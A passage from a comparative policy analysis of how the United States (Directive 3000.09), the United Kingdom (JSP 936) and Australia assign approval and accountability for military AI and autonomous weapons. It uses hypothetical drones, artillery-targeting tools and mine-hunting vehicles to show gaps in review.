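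The word "intended" leaves some room for argument. Software that can track a vehicle and recognise a tank may already have most of what it needs to attack without an operator. The programme could still describe the munition as one that always waits for a person, and the exemption would apply. The directive forbids combatant commanders to use or modify an exempt weapon in ways that fall outside the exemption unless they obtain specific approval. That rule depends on the commander recognising that a new setting or software update has taken the weapon outside the exemption.

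With the third weapon, the operator names a model of tank, marks out a search area and launches the munition, and the software attacks any tank of that model it finds. Under the directive, an operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks as a "specific target group", but not a type of tank. The weapon is lethal and offensive, so no exemption applies and it needs both approvals. The attacking version of the hypothetical drone needs both approvals for the same reasons. The scouting version carries no weapon, so the directive does not cover it.

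A modified weapon needs two new approvals if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that it falls outside what the officials approved. A drone approved for summer and retrained for snow might well need them, since both its algorithms and its environment have changed. A smaller update would require only testing. The directive does not specify who decides whether a difference is substantial, so much depends on how precisely the officials wrote the original approval. If they approved "daylight use in open country without snow cover", the programme would find it hard to argue that the approval covers the winter version.

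The directive is clearer than the rules on legal review about adding software to an old weapon. If new software makes a non-autonomous weapon autonomous, the weapon needs senior review unless an exemption applies, no matter how long it has been in service.

### Who approves, and what they check

The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. Each review requires approval from all three of its officials, so on paper any one of them can stop a weapon. The 2012 directive gave the decisions to the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The Pentagon later split the acquisition post in two.

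The first review comes before "formal development". For major programmes, formal development begins at Milestone B, the decision to start engineering a product for production. For others, it begins after the preliminary design review that ends the technology development phase. Laboratory work and field experiments don't need senior approval, and in 2023 these still included the Air Force's drone wingmen and some of the Navy's uncrewed ships. The military may therefore have spent years on a weapon before the officials first see it. It is harder for the military to avoid the second review by calling a weapon an experiment, because the directive defines fielding to include putting a prototype into operational use.

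| Subject | Checks before formal development | Checks before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design gives commanders and operators the means to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, doctrine and training allow it |
| Time and place | The design keeps attacks within the limits commanders intend; otherwise the weapon stops or asks an operator | No separate check |
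| People and objects that are not targets | The design and planned use account for the risks | No separate check |
| Failure and interference | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in data, use and surroundings |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
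| Operators | No separate check | They have adequate training, a readable interface and clear ways to switch functions on and off |
| AI principles | Plans exist for consistency with them | Deployment and use will be consistent with them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

Even after performing well in trials, the drone would fail the second review if its supplier could not correct its software quickly. For the monitoring check, officials must also consider what happens after approval, when snow falls or the enemy changes its camouflage.

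But the directive sets no maximum error rate for a weapon. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while accomplishing the mission, and adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never firing. The research under secretary is supposed to oversee the creation of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. If a weapon has no such thresholds, the three officials have to decide for themselves whether one tractor in fifty is acceptable.

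The officials must verify that lawyers have completed a legal review in coordination with the Pentagon's general counsel, but the checklist does not require the review to be favourable. Another passage requires the services to support only weapons that are consistent with applicable law, and all three officials seem unlikely to sign if the general counsel has objected. Still, the directive does not give the lawyers an approval of their own, so their conclusion reaches the decision through those officials.

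An Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group helps the officials prepare. Its members represent the three under secretaries, the general counsel, the CDAO, the Pentagon's independent test office (DOT&E) and parts of the Joint Staff. All must be federal employees or serving military personnel, so no outside engineer or ethicist can be a member. The CDAO can raise the responsible AI principles in the group, but it cannot block a weapon that the approving officials want.

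Programme staff can also ask the group whether their weapon needs senior review, but they do not have to. The directive requires the acquisition under secretary to ensure that programmes document any decision that an exemption applies, before development and again before fielding. It does not name anyone outside the programme who must agree with that decision. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked for greater clarity about who determines when a review is necessary, and this seems to be the most important weakness in the process. A programme that classifies its munition as semi-autonomous does not have to go to the three officials for review, and they may not know that it exists.

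### The waiver for urgent need

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in "cases of urgent military need". Only the officials who conduct the reviews can request a waiver, and any one of them can do so alone. Suppose the vice chairman wants the drone in a war zone by spring, but the policy under secretary refuses to approve it. The vice chairman can request a waiver, and if the deputy secretary grants it, the under secretary's refusal no longer prevents fielding. The waiver therefore works as an appeal against a veto, whether or not that was intended.

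The directive does not define urgent military need, set an expiry date for a waiver or require the officials to carry out the missed review later. A waiver covers only the senior approvals and the checks attached to them. The directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review remain in force, so a drone that entered service under a waiver should still have test results and a lawyer's opinion, but the three officials would not have to confirm that either was adequate.

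The deputy secretary can set the review aside, and the Barrier Removal Board might also be able to waive it because, like the American legal review, it rests on departmental policy. The secretary of defense can rewrite the directive itself. The approving officials are senior enough that a programme manager or service chief cannot simply overrule them, but the department's leaders can remove their veto.

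The approving officials also differ in their independence. The acquisition and research under secretaries are responsible for bringing new equipment forward, and may have supported the weapon long before it reached them for approval. The policy under secretary is less involved in the purchase and has more reason to consider allies, escalation and civilian deaths. Because all three must agree, the more detached officials can block a weapon that a colleague supports.

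### What is known about its use

In March 2019, more than six years after the first directive, the Pentagon's press office said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Breaking Defense suggested that either no programme had yet combined enough autonomy with the power to kill, or any that did had received a waiver. Programmes may also have designed their weapons to stay within the exemptions, in which case the rule would have influenced what the Pentagon built without anyone submitting a request.

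After the 2023 revision, officials stopped giving even that much information. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes months of unsuccessful questions about whether any weapon had gone through the process. One senior official said in August 2023 that "we have started that process", but added that the subject was classified. This suggests the Pentagon had at least begun to apply the new procedure, but not that any weapon had completed it. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the Pentagon as still "largely unforthcoming" in June 2026.

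No public figures appear to exist for the number of weapons reviewed, approved, refused or waived since 2019. Congress is entitled to know more. The Congressional Research Service lists three duties that Congress has written into successive defence laws:

- The secretary of defense must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, with a description and reasons.
- Each year until the end of 2029, the secretary must send those committees a comprehensive report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.
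- The Pentagon must notify Congress of any waiver issued under the directive.

The last of these duties, from the defence act for 2026, matters most for the veto because a deputy secretary who bypasses the review must now tell legislators. As summarised, none of the duties specifically covers refusals or programmes' decisions that a weapon is exempt. A committee could receive every required document and still not learn that a munition had avoided review because somebody called it semi-autonomous. The summary also does not mention any duty to publish the reports.

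### The order to rewrite the directive

President Trump's national security memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. As of early December, no revised text, or report that one exists, appears to be public. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued an update without releasing it. If it did make changes, the defence committees should have received notice within 30 days. The 2023 text remains the latest available to the public, which cannot tell what any update changed or whether it kept the senior review.

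The memorandum gives only general instructions on what the update should contain. The White House wanted the update to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and to fit a wider policy of faster adoption and fewer "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The same policy calls for rigorous testing and for systems that people can monitor and correct. A secretary could cite the policy to shorten or lengthen the list of checks. The memorandum does not mention the senior review, but its criticism of earlier administrations for having "imposed undue bureaucracy" makes a shorter list seem more plausible.

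Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona and a Marine Corps veteran, objected within a week. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks of a revision that sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced commanders' ability to use their judgement. He argued that hastily fielded weapons could kill American troops or civilians in countries that host American bases. An enemy might trick a weapon into causing such an incident, hoping that the host government would expel American forces. The Office of Senator Gallego (2026) published several of his questions, including whether the Pentagon had assessed this danger, and asked for answers by 26 June.

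His argument should matter even to people who want more autonomous weapons, since losing an air base could reduce military power by more than the weapons add. But he argues against weak reviews, which the memorandum does not order. Ninety days is a short time to rewrite a policy that had been in place for more than three years, but the Pentagon could have used it to make modest changes.

Those who favour an update do not necessarily want fewer weapons reviewed. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon should cover software that runs a "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The present directive applies to weapons individually. An army could link a camera drone, a program that ranks targets and a missile battery, and each might escape senior review even if people had little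 time to intervene between the steps. Treating the whole chain as a weapon could close this gap, unless the new version also exempted it. Tan, who thinks the definitions need an update but not an overhaul, is more cautious about replacing terms that programmes already use.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027, finished on 10 June, would put the review into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would also require ways for operators to supervise and stop a weapon, records of how it selected targets, and a central collection of data on failures and near misses. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

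A statute would make the senior review much stronger. The secretary could no longer abolish it by reissuing a directive, and the Barrier Removal Board could not waive it as mere policy. The deputy secretary's waiver might survive, depending on the final wording. The House committee's version is weaker. The Pentagon would be asked to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive, but it would keep more discretion. In the summer, the Arms Control Association thought it uncertain whether the Senate provisions would pass the full Congress.

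### New offices for drones

On 29 June 2026, Hegseth signed the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), which created the post that would probably oversee the hypothetical drone. There is no public indication that its holder can give or withhold approval under Directive 3000.09. The document's references include presidential orders on "drone dominance" and on faster defence purchasing, so the post is part of the department's purchasing side. A manager responsible for delivering drones would more likely prepare requests for the three officials, and would have a strong interest in whether a drone needed their approval at all.

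On 30 September, Hegseth also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that planners want it operating by 1 October 2027. They intend to discuss the command's proposed purchasing and "service-like" authorities with Congress by the end of December. According to the memo, if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the secretary is expected to delegate whatever powers are available.

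Neither the memo as Vincent describes it nor the 2023 directive makes the new command an approving authority. The closest comparison is Special Operations Command, which develops some of its own equipment. Under the directive, its commander must, like the heads of the military services, test autonomous weapons, arrange legal reviews and submit weapons to the senior officials when necessary. If Autonomous Warfare Command received similar powers, it would buy drones and prepare forces to fight with them. It would also be the first to judge whether a new drone was exempt, unless a revised directive gave that decision to someone else.

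## Ethical risk ratings and responsible AI officers in the United Kingdom

Britain rates the ethical risk of each use of AI, and the rating determines who has to approve it, whereas the American senior review depends on whether a weapon is autonomous. The British procedure covers weapons as well as software that spots objects in surveillance footage, plans supplies or helps a personnel office. It does not apply to search engines, predictive text or low-risk office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot.

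The rules are in Part 1 of Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), the British directive on dependable AI discussed in earlier sections. The UK Ministry of Defence issued the latest public version in November 2024. Part 2 is for guidance on how to comply.

### From risk assessment to approval

Project teams must assess ethical risk at the start of a project, and again when a material change in its scope or outputs suggests that the overall risk has changed. They identify everyone the system might affect, including the targets of military action, and consider harms from physical injury to discrimination. The intended military effect does not count as a harm, but the team should show that the benefit of using AI outweighs any wider harm.

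Each use then receives one of five ratings, based on the severity and likelihood of possible harm. The ratings correspond to three levels of approval, and severe and critical risks appear to share the top level.

| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Secretary, or ministers by exception |
| Major | A body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the Joint Requirements Oversight Committee or the Investments Approvals Committee |
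| Moderate or minor | The main organisation concerned, such as the Army, which may delegate the decision to its ordinary business processes |

These levels apply regardless of cost, so a cheap trial of target-recognition software could go to a minister even though its budget alone would never have brought it to one. This is a strength of the British system, because defence ministries usually reserve their most senior scrutiny for their most expensive projects, and software that helps to choose targets can be cheap.

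Each of these approvers holds a veto, but Part 1 does not describe what happens after a refusal, or whether the project can appeal to someone more senior. It also does not explain how teams should score impact and likelihood. That guidance belongs in Part 2, an ethical risk assessment toolkit. *Supporting Resources*, a web page for a set of AI ethics cards made with the ministry's research laboratory, describes the toolkit as "not currently available to the general public", so outsiders do not know what makes a risk severe.

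### "Must", "should" and tailoring

JSP 936 uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for good practice, which staff are to consider and apply as far as they can. Several of the strongest safeguards use "should", so they are only recommendations.

| Subject | Must | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Give each use an overall rating, which determines the level of approval | Combine impact with likelihood, and choose the approver according to the risk left after mitigation |
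| Staff | Appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer in each main organisation | Have an ethics manager and independent ethics assurance on large or ethically risky projects |
| AI from abroad | Satisfy the senior officer that it meets British policy | No separate recommendation |
| British AI shared with allies | No separate requirement | Satisfy the senior officer, as far as possible, that allies will use it in line with British policy |
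| Older systems | Tailor the rules where the system cannot meet them | Bring the system into line as far as possible |

Tailoring means adapting the directive to a system that cannot meet all of it. For example, engineers often cannot trace each requirement for a neural network to the code that fulfils it, as they can with ordinary software, because the network has learned its behaviour from data. A team that tailors the directive must assess the additional risk and manage it along with the project's other risks.

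In effect, this is a waiver that Part 1 does not require anyone in particular to grant. The added risk might raise the project's rating so that someone more senior has to approve it, which would be a sensible check. But the rating depends on how the team scores the risk of leaving out a requirement, and a team that thought the requirement important would probably have tried harder to meet it.

### How a severe risk can become moderate

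Suppose the British Army wants a tool that marks possible enemy vehicles in drone footage for artillery officers. The project team first assesses the risk without safeguards. If the tool marks a tractor as a tank, the artillery could kill a farmer and anyone nearby, and trials suggest that such mistakes are common in snow. The team rates the risk as severe, which would send the project to the Second Permanent Secretary.

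The team then plans four mitigations. Units will use the tool only in open country, the supplier will retrain it on winter images, and officers will take a course on its typical errors and check each marked vehicle against a second source before firing. A mistaken strike would be just as deadly, but the team now considers one unlikely and lowers the rating to moderate. The Army can now approve the tool itself or delegate the decision to a lower level. The tool does not go to the defence-wide committees that handle major risks.

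JSP 936 recommends that the level of approval follow the residual risk, which is the risk that remains if controls are "in place and working as intended". When the team makes its first assessment, however, nobody has collected the winter images or taught the course, so the rating is a forecast that by definition assumes the safeguards will work.

Some invented figures show how much this assumption can matter. The team estimates a 20% chance of at least one mistaken strike during a deployment without mitigations, and a 2% chance with all of them working. Suppose there is also a 25% chance that the mitigations fail completely, perhaps because tired officers stop checking the second source. The overall chance is then 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 20%, or 6.5%, which is more than three times the 2% used for the moderate rating.

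Whoever judges the mitigations therefore also affects who approves the tool, but Part 1 does not name this person. Senior leaders, advised by qualified staff, must review the ethical risks and keep evidence for their decisions, but these leaders and staff may all work for the organisation that wants the tool. If the Second Permanent Secretary refused the project, the team could add mitigations, lower the rating and ask the Army to approve it instead. Part 1 does not require the team to return to the Second Permanent Secretary.

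There are still good reasons to use residual risk. Almost any tool that helps aim artillery looks like a severe risk without safeguards, so a rule that ignored safeguards would send many projects to a few busy people. It would also give teams less reason to make their tools safer. To reduce the problem, someone outside the Army could confirm the effect of the mitigations before the project moved to a lower level of approval. Using residual risk is only a recommendation, so a cautious organisation could also send the project to a higher level of approval.

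The directive gives special attention to AI in "kinetic effects", meaning physical force such as shelling, and to novel or contentious uses. It refers such projects to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, the ministry's AI policy team, but the wording leaves unclear whether this covers all of them or only those whose rating already warrants top-level ownership. If it covers only those, the artillery tool would escape this check too once its rating fell.

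### What responsible AI officers can do

A Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO) is a senior leader who oversees how one of the Ministry of Defence's main organisations adopts AI. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a public summary of these officers' first statements, lists seventeen organisations that have nominated one. They include the Army, the Royal Navy, the body that buys most military equipment, the Hydrographic Office and Sheffield Forgemasters, a steel company.

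JSP 936 gives the officers some duties that sound like powers to refuse. When a project moves from development into use, the RAISO of the receiving organisation "must understand and accept the risk". If the Army's RAISO refused to accept the risk of the artillery tool, the handover would lack a compulsory step. The officer must also be satisfied, through delegated staff, that foreign AI and data meet British policy. That duty has become more important since August 2026, when an agreement gave Britain access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the agreement lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data.

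The 2025 summary describes a more limited role, which it calls "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical". RAISOs ensure that their organisations have suitable processes, training and ways to escalate concerns. They do not develop, test or certify AI, and they are not responsible for assuring or deploying individual systems. Project leaders manage most risks locally and pass the more serious ones upwards.

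These accounts are hard to reconcile because JSP 936 requires the RAISO to accept each system's risk, but an officer who does not assess individual systems is poorly placed to refuse one. In practice, the RAISO probably relies on a specialist's judgement and checks that the specialist was suitable. Neither document describes a case in which a RAISO refused a system, or identifies who would settle the resulting dispute.

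RAISOs may also not hear about every project. All projects that use AI must identify their organisation's RAISO, but only those with "medium or high" risk must inform the officer that they exist. The approval table has no ratings called medium or high. Most people would treat a moderate rating as medium, so the artillery team should inform the Army's RAISO. If the project were rated minor, the officer would have to find out about it some other way.

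The RAISO's independence is also limited. The head of each organisation may delegate authority to its RAISO, who then oversees the projects of the person they work for. JSP 936 recommends a separate ethics manager and independent ethics assurance for large or risky projects, but allows someone with another job, such as a safety or quality manager, to act as ethics manager. This seems reasonable where staff are scarce, as long as that person can show the necessary competence and independence.

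### What the officers reported in 2025

In its October 2025 summary of the organisations' annual assurance statements, the Ministry of Defence described its use of responsible AI practices as "at a formative stage". Most organisations included AI in their strategies to some extent, and over half had introduced ethics guidance and training. A minority were not yet using AI. Some organisations had adapted the ministry's central assurance framework to their own work, so that teams could build the principles into a system instead of adding them later.

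Every statement mentioned a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced staff, which the ministry called the most significant challenge. Many RAISOs relied on technical experts who helped them in addition to their main jobs. This had worked for selected projects but would be difficult to sustain as organisations adopted more AI. Larger organisations wanted dedicated teams. Some had begun to appoint working-level responsible AI officers in their units. Much like safety officers, these officers could report incidents and pass concerns to the RAISO.

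The shortage affects the risk ratings. Judging whether retraining will make the artillery tool reliable in snow requires someone who understands both the model and the images. If the Army has few such people, they probably work on the project, and the officials who review the rating may have to take their word for it. Requiring a more senior person to approve severe risks doesn't help much if nobody qualified can challenge a claim that the risk has become moderate.

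The statements also identified a "pressing need for more consistent contract terms". Organisations without the expertise to judge suppliers risked duplicating each other's work, and their staff might end up rejecting poor tools. The ministry encouraged RAISOs to work with commercial teams on contract terms that reflected its responsible AI policy, but did not authorise RAISOs to block contracts that lacked those terms.

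The findings summarise what the organisations reported about themselves. They admitted to skill shortages, which makes their statements more credible, but the ministry published neither the statements nor the evidence behind them. The ministry concluded that "the level of governance matches the level of AI activity" without giving the number of AI systems at each risk rating. The summary also does not include the number of projects that went to the Second Permanent Secretary or ministers, or any example of a refusal. Annual totals would show whether teams often used mitigations to avoid the top level of approval.

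### The AI Ethics Advisory Panel

The AI Ethics Advisory Panel, which the ministry established in 2021, can only advise, so its influence depends on how often it meets and whether officials consult it before they decide.

The panel met for an hour and a half on 3 December 2025. It was the panel's eleventh meeting and the first since February, according to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes*. The outside participants included professors from Oxford and Portsmouth, an engineer from the arms company BAE Systems, the head of an analytics firm and Richard Moyes, who runs the campaign group Article 36. An exchange officer at the Pentagon's CDAO attended in a personal capacity. This is a broad range of views for a military advisory body.

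The Ministry of Defence credits the panel with advice on the 2022 AI strategy and the five AI principles. *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022), a post by RTAU, a government unit for responsible technology, describes the principles as joint work between the unit and the ministry. The panel has since reviewed draft policies and real case studies, but the ministry has not said whether the panel's comments changed any of the systems.

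At the December meeting, officials asked for ideas on updating the 2022 policy. Members wanted a revised version to cover AI agents and cyber security, define "AI assurance" and "responsible AI", and discuss the ethical risks of not using AI. They also wanted officials to create ways for people to disagree with a machine. The Ministry of Defence minutes record these as discussion points and do not show which ones officials accepted.

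In a talk on decision-support systems in targeting, Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute argued that a false output causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. He said safeguards should therefore focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard outputs. By this reasoning, the check against a second source is the most important of the four mitigations in the artillery example.

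One difficulty with that approach, raised in the discussion that followed, is that oversight may change gradually as people adapt their work to the software, even if each system looks acceptable on its own. Systems used long before an attack may also influence it in ways that are hard to see. An officer could check the artillery tool's suggestion against a second source without realising that another AI system had produced that source. One participant suggested that future doctrine should track where different AI systems had informed a series of smaller decisions, and how people had checked them.

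Members asked to meet more often so that they could help with policy and practical questions, and the chair agreed that officials would prepare a schedule. An advisory body that goes ten months without meeting can comment on a strategy, but it will miss many decisions about individual systems.

### Whether the approvers have changed

As of early December 2026, no public document appears to have replaced the approval table in JSP 936, although several reforms since 2024 could have changed who approves high-risk AI.

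The head of the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit told the panel in December 2025 about "emerging thinking" on a new AI policy, which might clarify governance. No finished policy appears to have followed. The ministry promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026. No later version appears to be public, though the ministry could have completed a review and left the text unchanged.

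The Defence AI Centre, which gives technical guidance within the ministry, published an *AI Practitioner's Handbook* in 2026. According to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, a law firm's summary, the handbook gives practical advice for each stage of a system's life. Teams complete a model card on what a model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. A system card covers the wider system and the setting in which people will use it. For the artillery tool, the model card might record its error rate in snow, and the system card would describe how officers receive and check its suggestions.

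The handbook also sets out what evidence teams should collect and how to escalate problems to project leaders and RAISOs. Suppliers do not have to appoint a RAISO. When Whittaker wrote, the Defence AI Centre was still developing the handbook's content on law, ethics and governance, which corresponds to the parts of JSP 936 that contain the risk ratings, approvers and RAISO duties. The chapters already available could make ratings better informed, but they did not change the approval table.

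Defence Reform, a reorganisation of the ministry, has made it less clear who is responsible for AI ethics. According to the December minutes, its main changes were complete, but detailed working relationships were still unsettled, including who would chair the ethics panel. At that meeting, the ministry's chief scientific adviser stood in for the director general for transformation, not for the Second Permanent Secretary, who had previously chaired the panel. Some responsibility for AI ethics may therefore have moved away from the Second Permanent Secretary. Under the published directive, however, that official still approves critical and severe risks, and the minutes mention no change to the directive.

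Even with the same approvers, teams may have less time to prepare their cases. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* describes a purchasing system, in operation since April 2026, that sends AI and other software through a three-month fast lane. The previous average was 6.5 years. The UK Government's public letter of June 2026, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*, described AI capabilities as doubling every four months. A team with three months to buy the artillery tool has a reason to prefer a moderate rating, since the Army can then approve it without going to a committee or the Second Permanent Secretary.

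### The case for existing lines of responsibility

Critics could fairly call much of this system self-assessment. An organisation rates its own project, judges its own mitigations, approves the project itself if the residual risk is low enough, and then reports on its own governance. In *Britain's military AI revolution*, published by the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) believes secrecy, dependence on private contractors and weak safeguards threaten human control. Cole and Wilkinson call for mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use AI. JSP 936 already makes testing compulsory, but it is a departmental policy that teams can tailor, so a legal requirement would be stronger.

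The Ministry of Defence's case begins with the people in its organisations who are already responsible for safety, money, law and military operations. In its 2022 AI strategy, the ministry wrote that there was "no single overall owner for AI in Defence". In 2025 it argued that AI had become too common to treat as experimental, and that organisations should manage it as they manage other technology. It also argued that keeping decisions at the lowest appropriate level would balance speed with safeguards. In its own statement, the Army warned against "overly bureaucratic" governance.

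There is a serious argument for leaving responsibility for AI risks with the officer responsible for the artillery tool. That officer controls its budget, schedule and conditions of use, and can correct a fault that an ethics office could only report. A separate AI authority might know little about artillery, and could give the officer an excuse to treat civilian harm as somebody else's responsibility. The officer's organisation already manages the danger of a gun misfiring, so it would be odd to remove its responsibility for the software that helps to aim the gun.

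But this argument applies less well to who should rate a risk than to who should own it. The Army can remain responsible for the artillery tool while an engineer from another organisation examines the winter trials and decides whether the mitigations justify a moderate rating. JSP 936 already recommends independent ethics assurance for some projects. Making it compulsory whenever mitigations would lower the level of approval a project needs would not change existing responsibilities, although the ministry would first have to find enough qualified engineers.

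## The accountable officer in Australia

Australia's policy on military AI makes an identifiable official answerable for each AI capability, and passes that duty to someone else as the capability moves from purchase into service. The Department of Defence released the policy, known as the Policy Settings, in March 2026. It relies mainly on the people who already buy, design and run equipment. Unlike the British directive, it has no scale of ethical risk and no separate network of responsible AI officers.

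The policy imposes three obligations. The first is lawfulness, which covers Australian law, the law of armed conflict and human rights law, and includes the duty to seek early advice on Article 36 reviews. The second is adherence to the five values-based principles compared earlier. The third is proportionate controls, which are tests, training, incident reviews and reporting that match the possible consequences of using the AI. A program that sorts invoices needs fewer controls than one that searches for mines, but officials must judge how many each needs.

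These obligations apply from research to decommissioning, in offices as well as in combat, and to every kind of AI, including the most advanced general-purpose models. They bind the department, the Australian Defence Force (ADF) and the Australian Submarine Agency. The Australian Signals Directorate, which handles signals intelligence and cyber security, applies its own framework, *Ethical AI in the ASD*. If the directorate built a tool and the ADF then adopted it, the rules governing the tool would change. The policy has no procedure for such a transfer, though the ADF would presumably need to find an Accountable Officer for the tool.

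### Who the Accountable Officer is

The Accountable Officer is the official "accountable for the capability in its present state in the technology life cycle". A footnote gives capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities as examples, all roles that existed before the policy. Broadly, a capability manager, often the chief of the navy, army or air force, must provide working equipment and people trained to use it. A sponsor makes the case for a capability and takes it through approval, and a design authority is responsible for the technical design.

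The officer can delegate authority down the chain of command, with suitable records, but remains accountable. Everyone else is accountable for their own contribution, even after the capability moves to the next stage. Nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, so an officer cannot avoid it by telling an inquiry that the software made the decision.

Australia's civilian departments use a similar title for a very different job. Guidance from the Digital Transformation Agency (2024) makes an agency's "accountable official" responsible for carrying out the government's AI policy and for notifying the Digital Transformation Agency of new high-risk uses. The official is not responsible for those uses unless the agency adds that duty, and the agency may split the role between several people. That policy did not cover Defence. Defence's version of the role makes an official answerable for the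 capability itself, which is a heavier burden, but does not require anyone to notify an outside agency about high-risk uses.

### Handing over an undersea vehicle

Suppose the Royal Australian Navy buys an uncrewed undersea vehicle to search harbour approaches for mines. Its software examines sonar images and marks objects that look like mines. The vehicle is unarmed, but a missed mine could kill the crew of a ship that later sails through the searched water.

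During acquisition, the Accountable Officer is the design authority, an engineer. In trials, the software finds 97% of practice mines on sand but only 80% on rock. The vehicle is due to pass to a capability manager in the Navy, who will be the next Accountable Officer. The policy requires the engineer to document and accept the technology's risks, limitations and controls, and to communicate them before the transfer.

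| What the policy requires | Possible entry for the mine-hunting vehicle |
|---|---|
| Risks | A ship may enter a channel that still contains a mine |
| Limitations | The software misses one practice mine in five on rock |
| Controls | The Navy will use it only over sand, and a sailor will check the sonar images before a channel opens |
| Control model | Operators set the route and a time limit; the vehicle surfaces if it loses its position |
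| Record of transfer | The names of both officers and the date on which accountability changed hands |

A control model describes how people control the system and how it interacts with other machines. The policy's examples include direct human supervision and teams of people and machines. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so nobody can supervise this vehicle minute by minute. The manager needs to know that before accepting the vehicle, and must also ensure that users have suitable training and support.

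The supplier then proposes using the vehicle over rock by searching each area twice. How much this helps depends on whether both searches miss the same mines. If the misses were independent, both searches would miss a given mine only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), making the vehicle almost as good on rock as on sand. But a mine hidden behind a boulder on the first search may well be hidden on the second, and if the misses coincide completely, the Navy still misses one mine in five. To accept this control responsibly, the manager needs advice from someone who understands how the misses are related, and the policy does not require that person to be independent of the project.

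It is also unclear when the manager must accept the risks. The engineer must communicate them before the transfer, but the duty to accept them falls on Accountable Officers, and the manager becomes one only at the transfer. A strict reading could make the manager answerable for the vehicle before accepting its risks. It makes more sense to treat acceptance as part of the transfer, so that the transfer cannot go ahead without it.

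Six months later, the supplier retrains the software to work better on rock. The manager is still the Accountable Officer, so no handover prompts a new review of the risks. The policy requires controls at every stage, including "ongoing assurance", and a careful manager would ask for new trials. But the policy does not specify which updates require the manager to document and accept the risks again.

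### Accountability without a clear veto

If the manager reads the results for rock and refuses to accept the vehicle, the handover should stop, because every capability needs an Accountable Officer and the Navy would not have one for this vehicle in service. That is close to a veto, but the policy does not specify what happens next. It does not identify who chooses the Accountable Officer or prevent a more senior officer from choosing someone more willing. The first officer's refusal might also go unrecorded, because the policy requires a record of accepted risks but does not mention refusals.

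Even if nobody disputes who the Accountable Officer is, that officer may be reluctant to refuse a system. A capability sponsor who has argued for the mine-hunting vehicle for years could end up deciding whether its limitations are tolerable. Everyone notices if the vehicle arrives late, but a mine it misses may not sink a ship until years later, if ever. The policy sets no particular penalty for wrongly accepting a system, so the officer has to guess how much being accountable will matter.

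The main argument for this arrangement, as in Britain, is that nobody can blame a separate ethics office. Australia's policy also makes it harder for one officer to blame another, because the manager answers for the conditions of use and the engineer for the trial results. An engineer who concealed the poor performance on rock would remain accountable after handing over the vehicle.

An independent engineer could still check the evidence while the manager remained accountable, as with the British artillery tool. The engineer could even have the power to refuse the vehicle.

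The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that accountable officials will reject too many systems. Its author works for a company that develops "cognitive" electronic warfare systems, which detect unfamiliar radio signals, choose how to jam them and learn from each encounter. Their behaviour may change by the hour. On this argument, a sensible official who will be blamed for any failure will not field a system whose behaviour nobody can fully predict.

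The article proposes that officials should answer for the quality of testing and supervision, just as soldiers answer for whether they acted reasonably and not for outcomes they could not have foreseen. The policy's principle on harm already sets a similar limit, since it covers harm that officials can reasonably anticipate. Applying this limit explicitly to individual accountability would help. Otherwise, officials may well reject unfamiliar systems that have no powerful supporters and accept risky ones that a minister has promised.

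The article is less convincing when it calls the policy's traceability requirement unachievable. Nobody can trace a decision through every parameter of a large neural network, but a jammer could record the signal it received, the software version it was running and the response it chose. The policy does not define how much detail "traceable" requires. In *From hardware to algorithms*, Veñegas reports that two senior defence officials described AI that presents commanders with options traceable to the source data. Such a record is much easier to produce than an explanation of how the network works internally.

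### The Defence AI Centre

Australia's Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre does not have an explicit power to refuse a system. According to the Department of Defence, the centre "governs, manages and accelerates" the use of AI. Its listed functions include AI strategy, professional development, innovation and work with other parts of government. It also develops "mechanisms to monitor and assure compliance" with policy.

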